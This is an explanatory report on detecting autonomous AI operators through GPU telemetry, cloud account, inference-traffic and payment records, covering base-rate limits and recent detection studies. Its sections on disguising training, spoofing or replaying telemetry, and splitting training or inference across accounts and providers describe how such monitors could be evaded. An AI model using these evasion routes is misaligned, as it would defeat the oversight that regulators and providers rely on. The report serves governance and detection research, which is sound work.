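# Compute, cloud, API and payment records as a pattern of life for AI operators

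## Pattern of life, and the records an AI operator leaves

A pattern of life is the set of habits that an outsider can infer from records of a person's, group's or system's activity. Intelligence analysts watch a target long enough to learn what it normally does, then look for departures, such as a car parked somewhere new or a radio station silent on a day when it usually transmits. Armies and computer security teams have used the method for decades, nearly always against people.

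An AI operator is an AI system that carries out a sustained operation itself and chooses its own steps, whether or not a person set the goal. It has no home or car to watch, but it needs processors, which somebody owns, and usually an account, which somebody has to open and pay for. The companies involved keep records, which are useful only if they show sufficiently regular and traceable habits.

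### From radio stations to user accounts

The method's older root is traffic analysis, the study of everything about a message except its contents. *The History of Traffic Analysis* (Borrmann, Kvetkas and colleagues, 2013), a brochure from the US National Security Agency, compares it to studying envelopes. The addresses and date stamps on someone's post can point to an illness or a debt without anyone opening a letter. Radio analysts worked from callsigns (the letters or numbers by which a station identifies itself), frequencies, transmission times, message volumes and each Morse operator's "fist", a personal way of keying that listeners learned to recognise. Armies changed callsigns and frequencies to avoid being tracked, but if they kept the old timetable, an analyst could use it to work out the new callsigns. By one estimate, traffic analysis in 1917 and 1918 located 50 to 60 percent of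 the German divisions and groupings on the British front.

A callsign could also mislead. On 31 May 1916, with the British fleet at sea before the Battle of Jutland, Rear Admiral Thomas Jackson asked naval intelligence about the callsign DK, which a report had placed in port at Wilhelmshaven. The analysts replied that DK was the personal callsign of the German commander, Admiral Scheer. They also knew that Scheer used another callsign at sea and left DK behind at headquarters to disguise his movements, but Jackson did not learn this because he asked nothing further.

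Modern military pattern-of-life analysis took shape in Iraq and Afghanistan. *Employing ISR* (Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell, 2008) describes how US special operations forces kept aircraft over a suspected site around the clock, a practice they called the Unblinking Eye. Tracking the network around the insurgent leader Abu Musab al-Zarqawi took more than 600 hours of surveillance and reconnaissance. After enough hours, analysts knew a target's gait, clothes, companions and parking habits, and could easily spot something unusual. But the cameras' field of view was too narrow to search a wide area, so analysts needed a lead from another source before they could start watching. No single source was enough. Intercepted signals could locate a target but might not reveal who it was, video could follow a man without identifying him, and an informant might know a target's intentions but not his exact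 location.

James Anderson carried the idea over to computers in 1980. According to Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Anderson reasoned that an intruder on someone else's account would show up in its logs through use at odd hours, or through an abnormal frequency, volume or pattern of access. MITRE's *Resource Access Pattern Analysis*, an entry in a catalogue of computer defences, describes how a detection system builds a baseline of normal activity. For a training period of perhaps 90 days, the system records the hour and weekday of each logon, the location, the device, the servers and data the user opened, and the length of the session. It makes a histogram of each, then checks every new session against the histograms and raises an alert when a value passes an anomaly threshold.

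A departure is only a value that is rare in the baseline. If an account has 400 logons in office hours and none at night, a logon at 3 a.m. will trigger an alert whether a thief has the password or the owner has flown to Tokyo. MITRE lists such harmless anomalies as a known weakness, along with attackers who move slowly enough never to look unusual. The method does most harm when its users treat unusual behavior as hostile. Geographical Imaginations' *Theory of the drone 3*, a commentary on the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, discusses the "signature strikes" of the US drone campaign, which killed unidentified people because their departures from normal rhythms supposedly marked them as an imminent threat.

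### What the method assumes about its target

A histogram of activity doesn't need a human subject. *Foundational technologies for activity-based intelligence* (Llinas and Scrofani, 2014) defines a related discipline by the activity and transactions of an entity, a population or an area, and an entity could be a program. But pattern-of-life analysis has worked as well as it has because people are so regular.

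A person has one body that has to sleep somewhere, which makes their movements predictable. *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a 2025 review, reports a theoretical ceiling of about 93 percent on that predictability. Most daily and weekly paths start and end at the same place, according to *Methodology for Mining, Discovering and Analyzing Semantic Human Mobility Behaviors* (2020), since people tend to go home. Social habits last too. In *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022) identified 52 percent of individuals in an anonymous dataset of more than 40,000 phone users, using only the record of who interacted with whom.

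Human habits change slowly. *Expanding the attack surface*, which tested how well location profiles identify people, found that accuracy fell by about 0.93 percentage points for each week between building the profile and using it. *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage* followed 3.5 million people for a year and found that they tried new apps and dropped old ones, but the number they used stayed constant. The study interprets this as a sign that there is a limit to how much people can manage at once.

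None of this need hold for an AI operator. It can run as many copies as its compute allows, so ten accounts active at the same moment might be ten actors or one. It works without rest, but so do many ordinary servers, so activity through the night does little to identify it. It can move between machines and between the companies that rent them out, so it has nothing like a home address. It can also change its underlying model, which is probably the biggest of the four problems for a baseline. A person's profile loses a percentage point a week, but an operator that switches models may pause, phrase requests and use tools differently from one hour to the next, making the old baseline wrong all at once.

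Some constraints still apply to an AI operator. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of what cloud companies could do for AI regulation, points out that the compute used to run a finished model (inference) rises with the number of copies and the speed at which they work. An operator that runs more copies of itself therefore has to use more of somebody's processors. Some habits come from the software around the model, so an agent that posts on a schedule will keep to it after a change of model, as long as the timer stays in place.

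### The four kinds of record

The traces of an AI operator fall to several companies, none of which has the whole picture.

| Record | Who holds it | What it typically contains | What the holder cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU telemetry | Compute provider | Processor and memory use, power draw, traffic between machines | The code, the data and the purpose of the work |
| Cloud account activity | Compute provider | Name, billing address, IP addresses, times of access, hardware ordered, hours used | Whether the details are genuine; whether a person or a program is giving the commands |
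| Inference traffic | Model provider | Request times, volumes, account keys and, where the provider keeps them, prompts and outputs | What the agent's tools do elsewhere; requests to rival models or to a model on the customer's own machine |
| Payments | Bank, card company or other payment firm | Payer, payee, amount, time | What the customer did with the service after paying |

The records a compute provider holds differ in how easily a customer can falsify them. *Governing Through the Cloud* assesses that customers can potentially fake much of the identifying information, such as names, addresses and devices. They can also reshape a workload to change its telemetry, though this would probably reduce performance. Billing data on which hardware they rented and for how long is difficult or impossible for them to alter. This is a problem for investigators, because the identifying information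 is the easiest to fake and the more reliable billing data doesn't show who the customer is. Know-your-customer checks, which require a provider to verify who a customer is, are meant to address this problem.

Compute services are typically designed so that the provider cannot inspect a customer's code or data. Some providers also sell "confidential" computing, which *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) describes as making such inspection technically impossible. The same proposal warns that it is not always clear what rented compute is for, since training a model and running one both take a great deal of it. Each provider also sees only the usage of its own services. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates metadata and billing records as the most immediately available way to monitor AI compute, since they are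 already in place for commercial reasons. Ansari finds that their main weakness is incompleteness, because they do not cover machines on a customer's own premises or add up usage across providers.

Which records exist depends on how the operator gets its model. If it calls a commercial model through an API (an interface that programs call), the model provider has a detailed log, but the telemetry comes from that provider's own processors, which run the customer's requests alongside everyone else's. If it runs an openly available model on rented processors, the compute provider has telemetry for that customer alone, and no model provider is involved. If it runs a model on hardware that its owner has bought outright, neither the model provider's log nor the compute provider's telemetry exists. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which tested ways of finding unapproved AI agents on company computers,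 gives a small-scale example. Its behavioural rules missed the agent with a local model because that agent opened no connection on the port that encrypted web traffic normally uses.

### Heavy users and scheduled programs

In an AI operator, the system repeatedly picks the next step itself for as long as the operation lasts. For example, a person might set a goal on Monday and read the result on Friday. Someone who approves each action is using AI heavily, but isn't running an AI operator. Heavy use can produce more inference traffic than an AI operator does, as when a programmer keeps a coding assistant busy for twelve hours a day or a company sends a million customer reviews through a model every night. But the programmer decides what to do next after reading each answer, and the nightly job follows steps that someone wrote in advance. Many arrangements fall in between, and one where a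 person glances at the work twice a day would be hard to classify even with full access to the logs.

Volume is therefore a poor sign of an AI operator, and so is automation by itself. *Detecting Shadow AI* included "twins" in its tests, harmless programs that differed from the agents only in which remote service they contacted. Rules based only on behaviour could not tell the twins from the agents. Knowing the remote service solved that problem, but it would not separate the heavy user from the AI operator, since both may be customers of the same model provider. They differ in their sequence of decisions, which the model provider can partly reconstruct from prompts if it keeps and checks them. A compute provider or a bank has to guess from timing and amounts, and its best evidence may be a pause in activity when the programmer stops for lunch.

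### Three tests for a regularity

Suppose an analyst does find a regularity in one of these records. Three tests decide what it is worth.

1. Is it stable over time? A baseline from March is useless in May if the customer's habits, or the model underneath them, have changed in between.
2. Does it set the AI operator apart from ordinary customers? Activity at 3 a.m. is perfectly stable for a backup service.
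3. Can anyone tie it to one actor? An account, a key or a payment card identifies an account, a key or a payment card. One actor may hold fifty of them, and fifty people in one company may share a single key.

Scheer's callsign would have passed the first two easily and failed the third on the one day that counted.

For timing, the usual measure of regularity is the coefficient of variation. Take the intervals between successive events, such as requests to a model, and divide their standard deviation by their mean:

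CV = σ / μ

Intervals of 58, 61, 60, 62 and 59 seconds have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 1.4, which gives a coefficient of variation of about 0.02 and indicates almost perfectly regular activity. Intervals of 2, 3, 1, 4 and 290 seconds have the same mean, but a burst of activity followed by a long silence raises the standard deviation to about 115 and the coefficient to about 1.9. Events that arrive at random, at a constant average rate, have a coefficient near 1. Dividing by the mean removes the scale, so an account that acts every minute can be compared fairly with one that acts every day. The coefficient ignores the order of the intervals, so it does not distinguish a customer who goes quiet every night from one who goes quiet at random. A low value suggests a timer, but a great many programs use timers.

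### Ten operators in a million accounts

Even a regularity that passes all three tests has to contend with rarity. Imagine a cloud company with 1,000,000 accounts, 10 of which belong to AI operators. (The ten is an assumption, chosen to make them rare.) Its detector catches 99 percent of AI operators and has a false-positive rate of 1 percent, meaning that it wrongly flags one innocent account in a hundred. That sounds excellent. It will flag 9.9 of the 10 AI operators on average. It will also flag 1 percent of the other 999,990 accounts, or about 10,000. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that are truly AI operators, is

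9.9 / (9.9 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1 percent. The company would have to investigate around a thousand innocent customers for every AI operator it found.

This is the base-rate problem, and it holds for any rare target. If π is the share of accounts that belong to AI operators, R is the detection rate and F is the false-positive rate, then precision equals πR / (πR + (1 − π)F). When π is tiny, F largely determines precision. Raising R from 99 to 100 percent would find only 0.1 more AI operators on average. For even half the alarms to be genuine, the company would have to reduce F to about 1 in 100,000.

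Axelsson arrived at a similar figure for computer intrusions in 1999. The example was a small installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson doubted that this rate was attainable, and expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring all alarms.

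Tests on AI agents have since borne this out. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined programs that read an agent's record of tool use and flag signs that an attacker has taken it over. In the eleven published evaluations it audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 percent of the test cases, far more than any company is likely to meet in practice. At a rate of 2 percent, a detector that ranked an attacked session above a clean one 88 percent of the time had a precision of 0.076 at its working threshold, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Applying the same error rates to a base rate of 10 in 1,000,000 gives roughly one genuine alert in 25,000. These results concern hijacked agents rather than AI operators, and detectors may improve, but they would have to improve a great deal to be useful at that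 rate.

Combining independent signals greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose the company has a second detector that is as accurate as the first but makes unrelated mistakes, and it investigates only the accounts that both flag. False alarms fall from 10,000 to about 100, while 9.8 of the 10 AI operators remain, so precision rises to about 9 percent. A third such detector reduces the false alarms to one and raises precision to about 91 percent. Each detector that flags an account multiplies the odds that the account belongs to an AI operator by 99.

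All of that depends on the signals being independent, and it is easy to count one fact several times. High processor use, high power draw and a large bill for GPU hours are three measurements of the same busy machine, and a customer who renders films overnight will score high on all three. If the second detector flags half of the accounts that the first one wrongly flagged, instead of 1 percent of them, about 5,000 false alarms remain and precision rises only from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Combining signals doesn't guarantee high precision. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) calculated the expected precision of a detector that combines several signals to spot failed agent runs as 25 percent if 5 percent of runs fail, and 6 percent if 1 percent do.

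Records of different kinds, such as request timing from a model provider and payments from a bank, seem most likely to be independent, since the innocent reasons for an odd result in one are less likely to produce an odd result in the other. But different companies hold those records, under different names and account numbers. Someone has to establish that both files describe the same customer before multiplying the two results together. An operator that spreads its work over many accounts makes that harder, much as people split bank transactions to stay below a reporting threshold, which is known as structuring.

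A good lead improves precision as much as a second detector. If a victim's report narrows the search to 1,000 accounts, one of which belongs to an AI operator, the original detector raises about ten false alarms and very probably flags the operator too, which again gives a precision of about 9 percent. Flynn and colleagues insisted on a start point because their cameras could not search a whole city. A cloud company with a million accounts needs one because it can investigate only a limited number of customers.

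## GPU telemetry: telling what a rented chip is doing

A compute provider that needs a lead could start with readings from its own graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run. GPUs measure their own temperature, power draw and activity, and the provider can collect these readings without inspecting a customer's code or data. The readings may show whether a GPU is training a model, which means changing the numbers (weights) that determine its behaviour, or only running a finished one.

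Earlier classifiers had reached about 95 percent accuracy on customers with no reason to hide anything, but in April 2026 Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested one against customers who had a reason to hide something. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reported such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*.

### Nine readings, once a second

NVIDIA's GPUs have counters that software can read through a standard interface called NVML. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of them: how busy the processor and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates at which data enters and leaves the GPU. They read each counter once a second, which does not measurably slow the work. The readings contain none of the customer's model, data or code.

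They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other things, such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering, physics simulations and idling. They disguised 421 of the training runs as something else.

They then cut the recordings into short windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 features for each one. Some were averages and ranges, and others described rhythm, such as how regularly the power draw rose and fell. They classified the windows with a random forest, in this case 400 decision trees that each learn from a random part of the data and then vote. The version they propose for real use has two stages. The first determines whether the GPU is doing machine learning at all and, if it is, the second determines whether it is training. They left the absolute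 levels of power and memory use out of the second stage because these vary between chips and a customer could imitate them.

The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It recognised 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of everything else as training. Shortening the window to five seconds made almost no difference.

Providers keep buying new chips, so a classifier needs to work on GPU models it wasn't trained on. Rahman and Tajdari tested this by holding out each of nine GPU models in turn and training on the other eight. The classifier scored 100 percent on eight of the held-out models and over 99 percent on the B200. (These figures appear to leave out the disguised runs, which would explain why they are higher than the overall result.) Training on a single GPU model worked much less well, and a classifier trained only on a consumer chip was often right less than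 half the time on data-centre chips. A provider therefore needs recordings from a variety of hardware, but probably doesn't have to start again with each new generation.

Even a small false-positive rate adds up. A server that does only inference produces 2,880 windows of 30 seconds a day, and if 3.06 percent of them raised a flag, that would be 88 false flags. The classifier's published precision of 97 percent comes from a collection in which 62 percent of the runs were training, and it would be lower wherever training is rarer. The non-training runs did not include inference for many users at once, which commercial chatbots do all day, so the study doesn't show how often the classifier would mistake that for training.

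### Why training looks different

To train a model, a GPU runs data through it to get a prediction (the forward pass), then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass). An optimizer then adjusts the weights, and the cycle repeats with new data. Inference needs only the forward pass.

The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. For a model with N weights, the approximate number of operations for each token (a word or part of a word) is

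inference: 2N

training: 2N + 4N = 6N

A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations to process a token in inference and about 420 billion to train on it. Rahman and Tajdari call this a fundamental constraint. A customer can spread training's extra energy use over a longer time or train less, but can't eliminate it and still update the weights.

A provider can't identify training from the ratio alone, because it doesn't know how many tokens the customer processed. Training on one million tokens takes as many operations as inference on three million. Rahman and Tajdari also looked at arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a GPU does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Of the 286 non-training configurations they tried, 101 fell within the range typical of training.

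The rhythm of a chip's activity is a better guide to its workload. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. The most recognisable part of training was the optimizer update, which inference lacks. Memory speed limits this step, so the processor has less to do and the power draw dips briefly before the next cycle. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy from recordings of only five seconds, even for models it had not seen before. The two teams got similar results with very different instruments, which suggests that the differences between workloads come from the work itself and not from a quirk of NVIDIA's counters.

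### Five rounds of disguise

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new ways to make training look like something else, measured how often the existing classifier still detected it, and then retrained the classifier.

| Round | Broad class of disguise | Detected by the previous classifier | Detected after retraining on other disguises only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
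| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combinations of these | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Spreading the training over several chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Disguises made with knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once the classifier had trained on examples of a disguise, it recognised that disguise every time. The last column better reflects real use, where a customer may invent a new disguise. For these figures, Rahman and Tajdari left out each family of disguises in turn, trained the classifier on the others and tested it on the missing one. Excluding round 5, the classifier missed an average of 6.2 percent of disguised training on single GPUs.

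The family left out of training often closely resembled others in the training data, though. For example, all four families of multi-GPU disguise were variations on the same few ideas from the same two researchers. A disguise designed by someone else might be less like the training data, so the figures in the last column probably overstate how well detection would work against it.

In round 5, the two ends of the range are for two kinds of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. The classifier recognised 87 percent of disguised fine-tuning that changed the whole model, but only 43 percent of a lighter kind that changes a small share of the weights. The lighter kind updates fewer weights, so its optimizer step is shorter and fainter.

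Even 43 percent could be enough over a long run. If each window's result were independent of the others, an hour of this disguised fine-tuning would produce about 52 flags and an hour of innocent work about 4, so a provider could easily tell them apart. But these errors tend to cluster. A classifier that mistakes a customer's program for training once will probably do so again an hour later, and a disguise that works for a minute may keep working all week.

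Rahman and Tajdari regard round 5 as a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, argues that it should be the normal assumption, because countries that don't trust each other would insist on inspecting any detector that a treaty required, and so everyone would know how it worked. The reply suggests publishing the method but keeping the measurement times secret. A commercial cloud company, by contrast, can keep its classifier secret and change it at any time. It would be unwise to rely on Rahman and Tajdari's version, however, because they have released it.

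The results on several GPUs are the most encouraging for monitoring large-scale training. GPUs that train a model together have to keep exchanging data, and the classifier can use traces of that traffic as well as of the computation. But the largest machine in the study had eight GPUs, and a frontier model needs thousands, spread over many machines with different connections between them. Rahman and Tajdari expect training to remain distinctive at that scale but have not tested it.

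### What a disguise costs

Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising training across 17 models and found that they reduced training speed by 28.1 to 69.3 percent, so a job that would normally take 100 days would take 139 to 326. When trained on three of the disguises and tested on the fourth, their detector still identified at least 99 percent of training in three of the four cases. In the remaining case, light fine-tuning mixed with inference, it detected only 48 to 88 percent, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the dip in power during the optimizer update raised detection to at least 98 percent.

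A customer who rents GPUs pays for the lost time, so disguise also has an effect on the bill, which is hard to falsify. A customer who claims to be running a small inference service and pays for three times the hardware it should need may be worth a closer look. (Or may just be bad at running an inference service.)

Some disguises also leave traces elsewhere in the machine. Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's total power use with a smart plug and compared it with what the GPU reported. The rest of the computer used about 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts with several of the disguises. The main processor was busy managing the disguise, which used extra power that the GPU's counters did not register.

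The cost of disguising a workload deters some operators more than others. Rahman and Tajdari consider disguise uneconomic at frontier scale, which seems right for a company whose competitors don't have to hide. According to the LessWrong reply, though, some actors do not care about economics: "they can pay and they can wait". Slower training deters even less when the job is small. If someone needs only two hours of fine-tuning, a disguise that stretches it to six is a minor nuisance.

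### Readings the customer cannot alter

All of Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that the telemetry is genuine. This is often reasonable when a customer rents GPUs in the cloud, because the customer controls the programs inside the rented machine, while the provider runs the system underneath and can take its readings there. Someone who owns the hardware, or rents a whole server and controls its operating system, could invent the readings or replay a recording of innocent work while running a secret training job. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement to the classifier can solve this, since the data that reaches it would look perfectly normal.

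Rahman and Tajdari list three protections a monitor would need on such a machine. The owner's software must be unable to change the counters. The hardware must sign each reading cryptographically, so that nobody can substitute or replay one. The machine must also prove that it is running the real monitoring program and not a version that labels every workload as inference. NVIDIA's GPUs can already prove some things about the software they are running, but the LessWrong reply notes that they do not yet protect the telemetry.

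Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe on the power cable mainly because it avoids the owner's software. But somebody has to install the probe, and they expect that an inspector would have to monitor it continuously on site. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) study the hardest case, in which an inspector can trust neither the computer nor the GPU. They look for signs of real activity in how long computations take and how they use memory.

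### A baseline for one machine

The classifiers described so far compare a customer's work with labelled examples of training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead compared a GPU with its own past, as pattern-of-life analysis does. The operator declares what the GPU will be doing, and an inspector records the current during that work. A program, which is given no examples of training, then flags anything unlike the recording.

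Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and idling. The monitor scored how unusual each five-second window was and flagged those above a threshold. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5 percent of windows in a separate recording of declared work would exceed it. To avoid reacting to every odd window, the monitor raised an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

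The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. On the final test day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a large provider with 10,000 GPUs would get about 27,000 false alarms a day.

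The method depends on a recording of normal work that is complete and free of training. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time that the GPU was idle. That makes the monitor useless, but the inspector would notice. It is much worse if the operator trains a model during the recording, because the training then counts as normal. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the threshold, training made up just over 5 percent of the total, which was enough to raise the threshold into the range of training scores. The monitor then missed one of the disguised runs completely, and it raised fewer false alarms than before, so nothing seemed wrong. A baseline of logons has the same weakness, since the activity of an intruder who is already present while the baseline is being recorded becomes part of the account's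 normal behaviour.

A cloud customer would also be harder to monitor than Kimpson's H200, which ran one small model exactly as declared. Most customers don't declare anything, and they change their software whenever they like. Each change would make the old recording outdated and set off alarms until the provider made a new one. Kimpson also did not test an operator who adapted a disguise to the detector.

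### Splitting a training run

Rules on AI training often apply above a certain amount of computation, such as 10^26 operations. A developer might therefore divide a large run among several providers to keep each part below the threshold, much as people split cash deposits to avoid bank reporting requirements, a practice known as structuring.

In 2024, splitting a training run among providers to stay below a regulator's threshold did not look very practical. A new frontier model typically needed about ten times as much computation as the one before it. If the threshold were set slightly above existing models, a developer would have to divide the next one among more than ten providers, and it would be difficult to find that many with enough capacity.

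*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026; first presented in 2025) argues that providers could still detect compute structuring. The provider first measures three things about each job: the total number of operations, the number per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. If all three exceed a threshold, the job counts as training. If only one or two do, it counts as potential training. The provider then adds up all the suspicious jobs from the same customer. It combines jobs that follow one another, in case each continues the training of the one before, and jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the total is above the legal limit, someone investigates.

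Seferis and Fist argue that customers can't defeat this by disguising a job, because they can add fake activity but can't remove the computation that training requires. They accept that a customer could train slowly enough to stay below the limit on operations per second, since a model that takes three years or more to train would be out of date by the time it was finished. They also accept a high rate of false alarms, which is more reasonable here than for a cloud company's million ordinary accounts, because very few customers rent enough hardware to train a frontier model.

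Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier training run, that all of them know who their customers really are, and that they report large jobs to each other or to a central body. Their argument depends heavily on these assumptions. They regard the reporting as technically easy but politically hard, because it would have to include both the United States and China. The identity checks matter just as much, because the method adds up jobs by customer, and a developer with five convincing identities would have five separate totals.

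It also assumes that machines training the same model have to exchange a lot of data, which is becoming less true. In ordinary training the machines synchronise after every step. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for, say, 100 steps before combining its results with those of the other sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that such methods can reduce synchronisation by a factor of about 500. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised once every 38 minutes.

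Seferis and Fist reply that even a thousandth of the usual traffic would be a large amount of data for a frontier model, and that it would arrive at regular intervals, which is itself a recognisable pattern. They concede that their method would fail if sites could train with almost no contact, for example by producing separate parts of a model and joining them at the end. Kryś and colleagues think that a developer could probably mask the pattern, and that detection will be difficult unless providers share information.

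More recent work supports their view. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer who owns many small sites, each with at most the computing power of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, and connects them at 100 megabits per second. With 34 such sites, the developer could perform the equivalent of 10^25 operations within about two years. The hardware would cost about $31 million, roughly three times as much as for a single cluster. Each site would need less than 40 megabits per second, while the average American internet connection can download at 310 and upload at 57. Rahman concludes that monitoring internet traffic probably won't work, and recommends tracking the chips and rewarding whistleblowers.

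These numbers are modeled estimates that go well beyond published results. The largest published run of this kind used about a twentieth as much computation, and Rahman based several of the efficiency estimates on experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model. Small sites also have limited memory, so the developer would have to train a smaller model than is ideal. The result would therefore be worse than the headline figure suggests, matching a well-planned run of about 6.4 × 10^24 operations.

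Rahman's developer owns the hardware. If the developer rented it instead, each provider could still recognise training on its own GPUs, because synchronising less often doesn't remove the backward pass. But each site would perform about 8 × 10^23 operations, just below the 10^24 that Seferis and Fist suggest as a threshold for a single job. Providers could lower the threshold, but they would then investigate more innocent customers. They would find it harder to discover that 34 modest customers, each behaving like an ordinary company that trains models, were the same developer.

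### An operator that never trains

GPU telemetry is a stable signal because it depends on the mathematics of training rather than on people's habits, which can change. Training a model in the usual way always requires a backward pass. But telemetry is poor at distinguishing AI operators from other customers, because it only identifies the kind of work. A university, a start-up and an AI operator that are all fine-tuning the same open model will look much the same. Connecting the work to an actor requires account and payment records.

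More importantly, an AI operator may have no reason to train anything. It can carry out a long operation using only inference, and the classifiers would correctly detect no training. Inference is also much easier to split up than training, because the copies of a model don't have to synchronise their weights. An operator could run one copy at each of ten providers without the loss of efficiency that Rahman calculated. The copies might exchange messages to coordinate, but a few pages of text are tiny compared with a model update.

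Telemetry can show more about inference than its volume, and more detailed measurements may help identify the model. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system called WAVE that distinguishes between kinds of inference with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. WAVE relies on a debugging tool that increases running time by 1,200 to 5,300 percent, so no provider could leave it on. Identifying the model would still not show whether a person or a program was choosing the next step.

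The most promising use is probably to detect a change in workload. If an account has run inference for three months and then begins to train, Kimpson's results suggest that a monitor could spot the change within seconds under good conditions. That would be a reason to look at the account, though plenty of ordinary companies start fine-tuning once they have collected enough data. An AI operator on a limited budget would also be more likely to fine-tune an existing model lightly than to train a new one, and light fine-tuning was the hardest disguised workload for both Rahman and Tajdari's classifier and Gargiulo and Kulp's to recognise.

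## Ordinary inference traffic: how stable is normal use?

An AI operator that never trains a model still has to send requests to one. The company running the model can log when each request arrives, which account sent it and how many tokens go in and out, without reading the text. To decide whether an account's log is unusual, the company needs to know what normal use looks like. Since 2025, several research teams have published studies of real traffic, mostly to help engineers plan capacity.

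### A few customers send most of the requests

*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba Cloud Model Studio, which hosts AI models for businesses. The data cover four months in total, with a week to a month for each model. The models include general-purpose models of several sizes, specialised models for coding and role-play, models that accept images or sound, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

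Requests to the general-purpose models came in bursts. Over 20-minute periods, the coefficient of variation of the intervals between requests was above 1, the value for purely random arrivals. Xiang and colleagues fitted three standard statistical distributions to the intervals, and a different one matched best for each model.

The burstiness also changed from day to day. Traffic to the largest model was bursty on Monday and Tuesday but steady by Thursday and Friday. Traffic to the role-playing model wasn't bursty on the day examined, probably because people were typing to a chatbot, whereas business software often submits requests in batches. Within a single day, a model's average input length could also vary by a factor of 1.63 and its average output length by a factor of 1.46.

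Xiang and colleagues explained much of this by separating the traffic by client. The smallest general-purpose model had 2,412 clients over two days, and 29 of them sent 90 percent of the requests, averaging about 740 times as many each as the other clients. When one of the 29 sent more requests, the figures for the whole model changed. A burst on Tuesday night coincided with a peak from the largest client, whose requests always came in bursts. That client also sent short prompts, so the model's average input length fell as the client's traffic rose in the early morning.

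The biggest clients' own habits hardly changed, except in how much they sent. One client of an image model sent pictures of exactly the same size all day, each about 1,200 tokens. When Xiang and colleagues generated artificial traffic client by client, it matched the real variation much better than traffic generated from overall averages.

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 depended less heavily on a few clients. It had 25,913 clients, and the top ten sent only half of the requests. Its traffic wasn't bursty either.

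This is fairly good news for pattern-of-life analysis, because a customer can be steady even when total traffic is not. But a baseline for the whole model would mostly describe its 29 largest customers, and a small account could change its habits completely without noticeably affecting the baseline. Xiang and colleagues also followed individual clients for only 24 to 48 hours, which is too short to show that a baseline would still work a month later. A "client" may also be an app with thousands of users, in which case its steadiness comes partly from averaging over them.

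### Stable classes of model

*FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite. It covers 1.48 billion requests made over four months to more than 50 models on a global marketplace, where customers can easily switch to a better or cheaper model. It groups the models by size and by whether they are "dense", using all their weights for every token, or "mixture-of-experts", using only some of them.

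The groups ranked in the same order of burstiness all week, from dense models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which had the lowest coefficient of variation, to mixture-of-experts models with more than 100 billion, which had the highest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that burstiness is inherent to how customers use each class of model.

This is consistent with the change that Xiang and colleagues saw between Monday and Friday. The burstiness of every group can rise and fall, as it did during each day, while the order of the groups stays the same. Each group also combines several models and their customers, so one large client has less influence.

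The two studies also calculate the coefficient differently. Xiang and colleagues use the intervals between requests. Zhang and colleagues count the requests in each second, then divide the standard deviation of the counts by their mean. If requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, the results are

from intervals: CV = 1

from counts: CV = 1 / √λ

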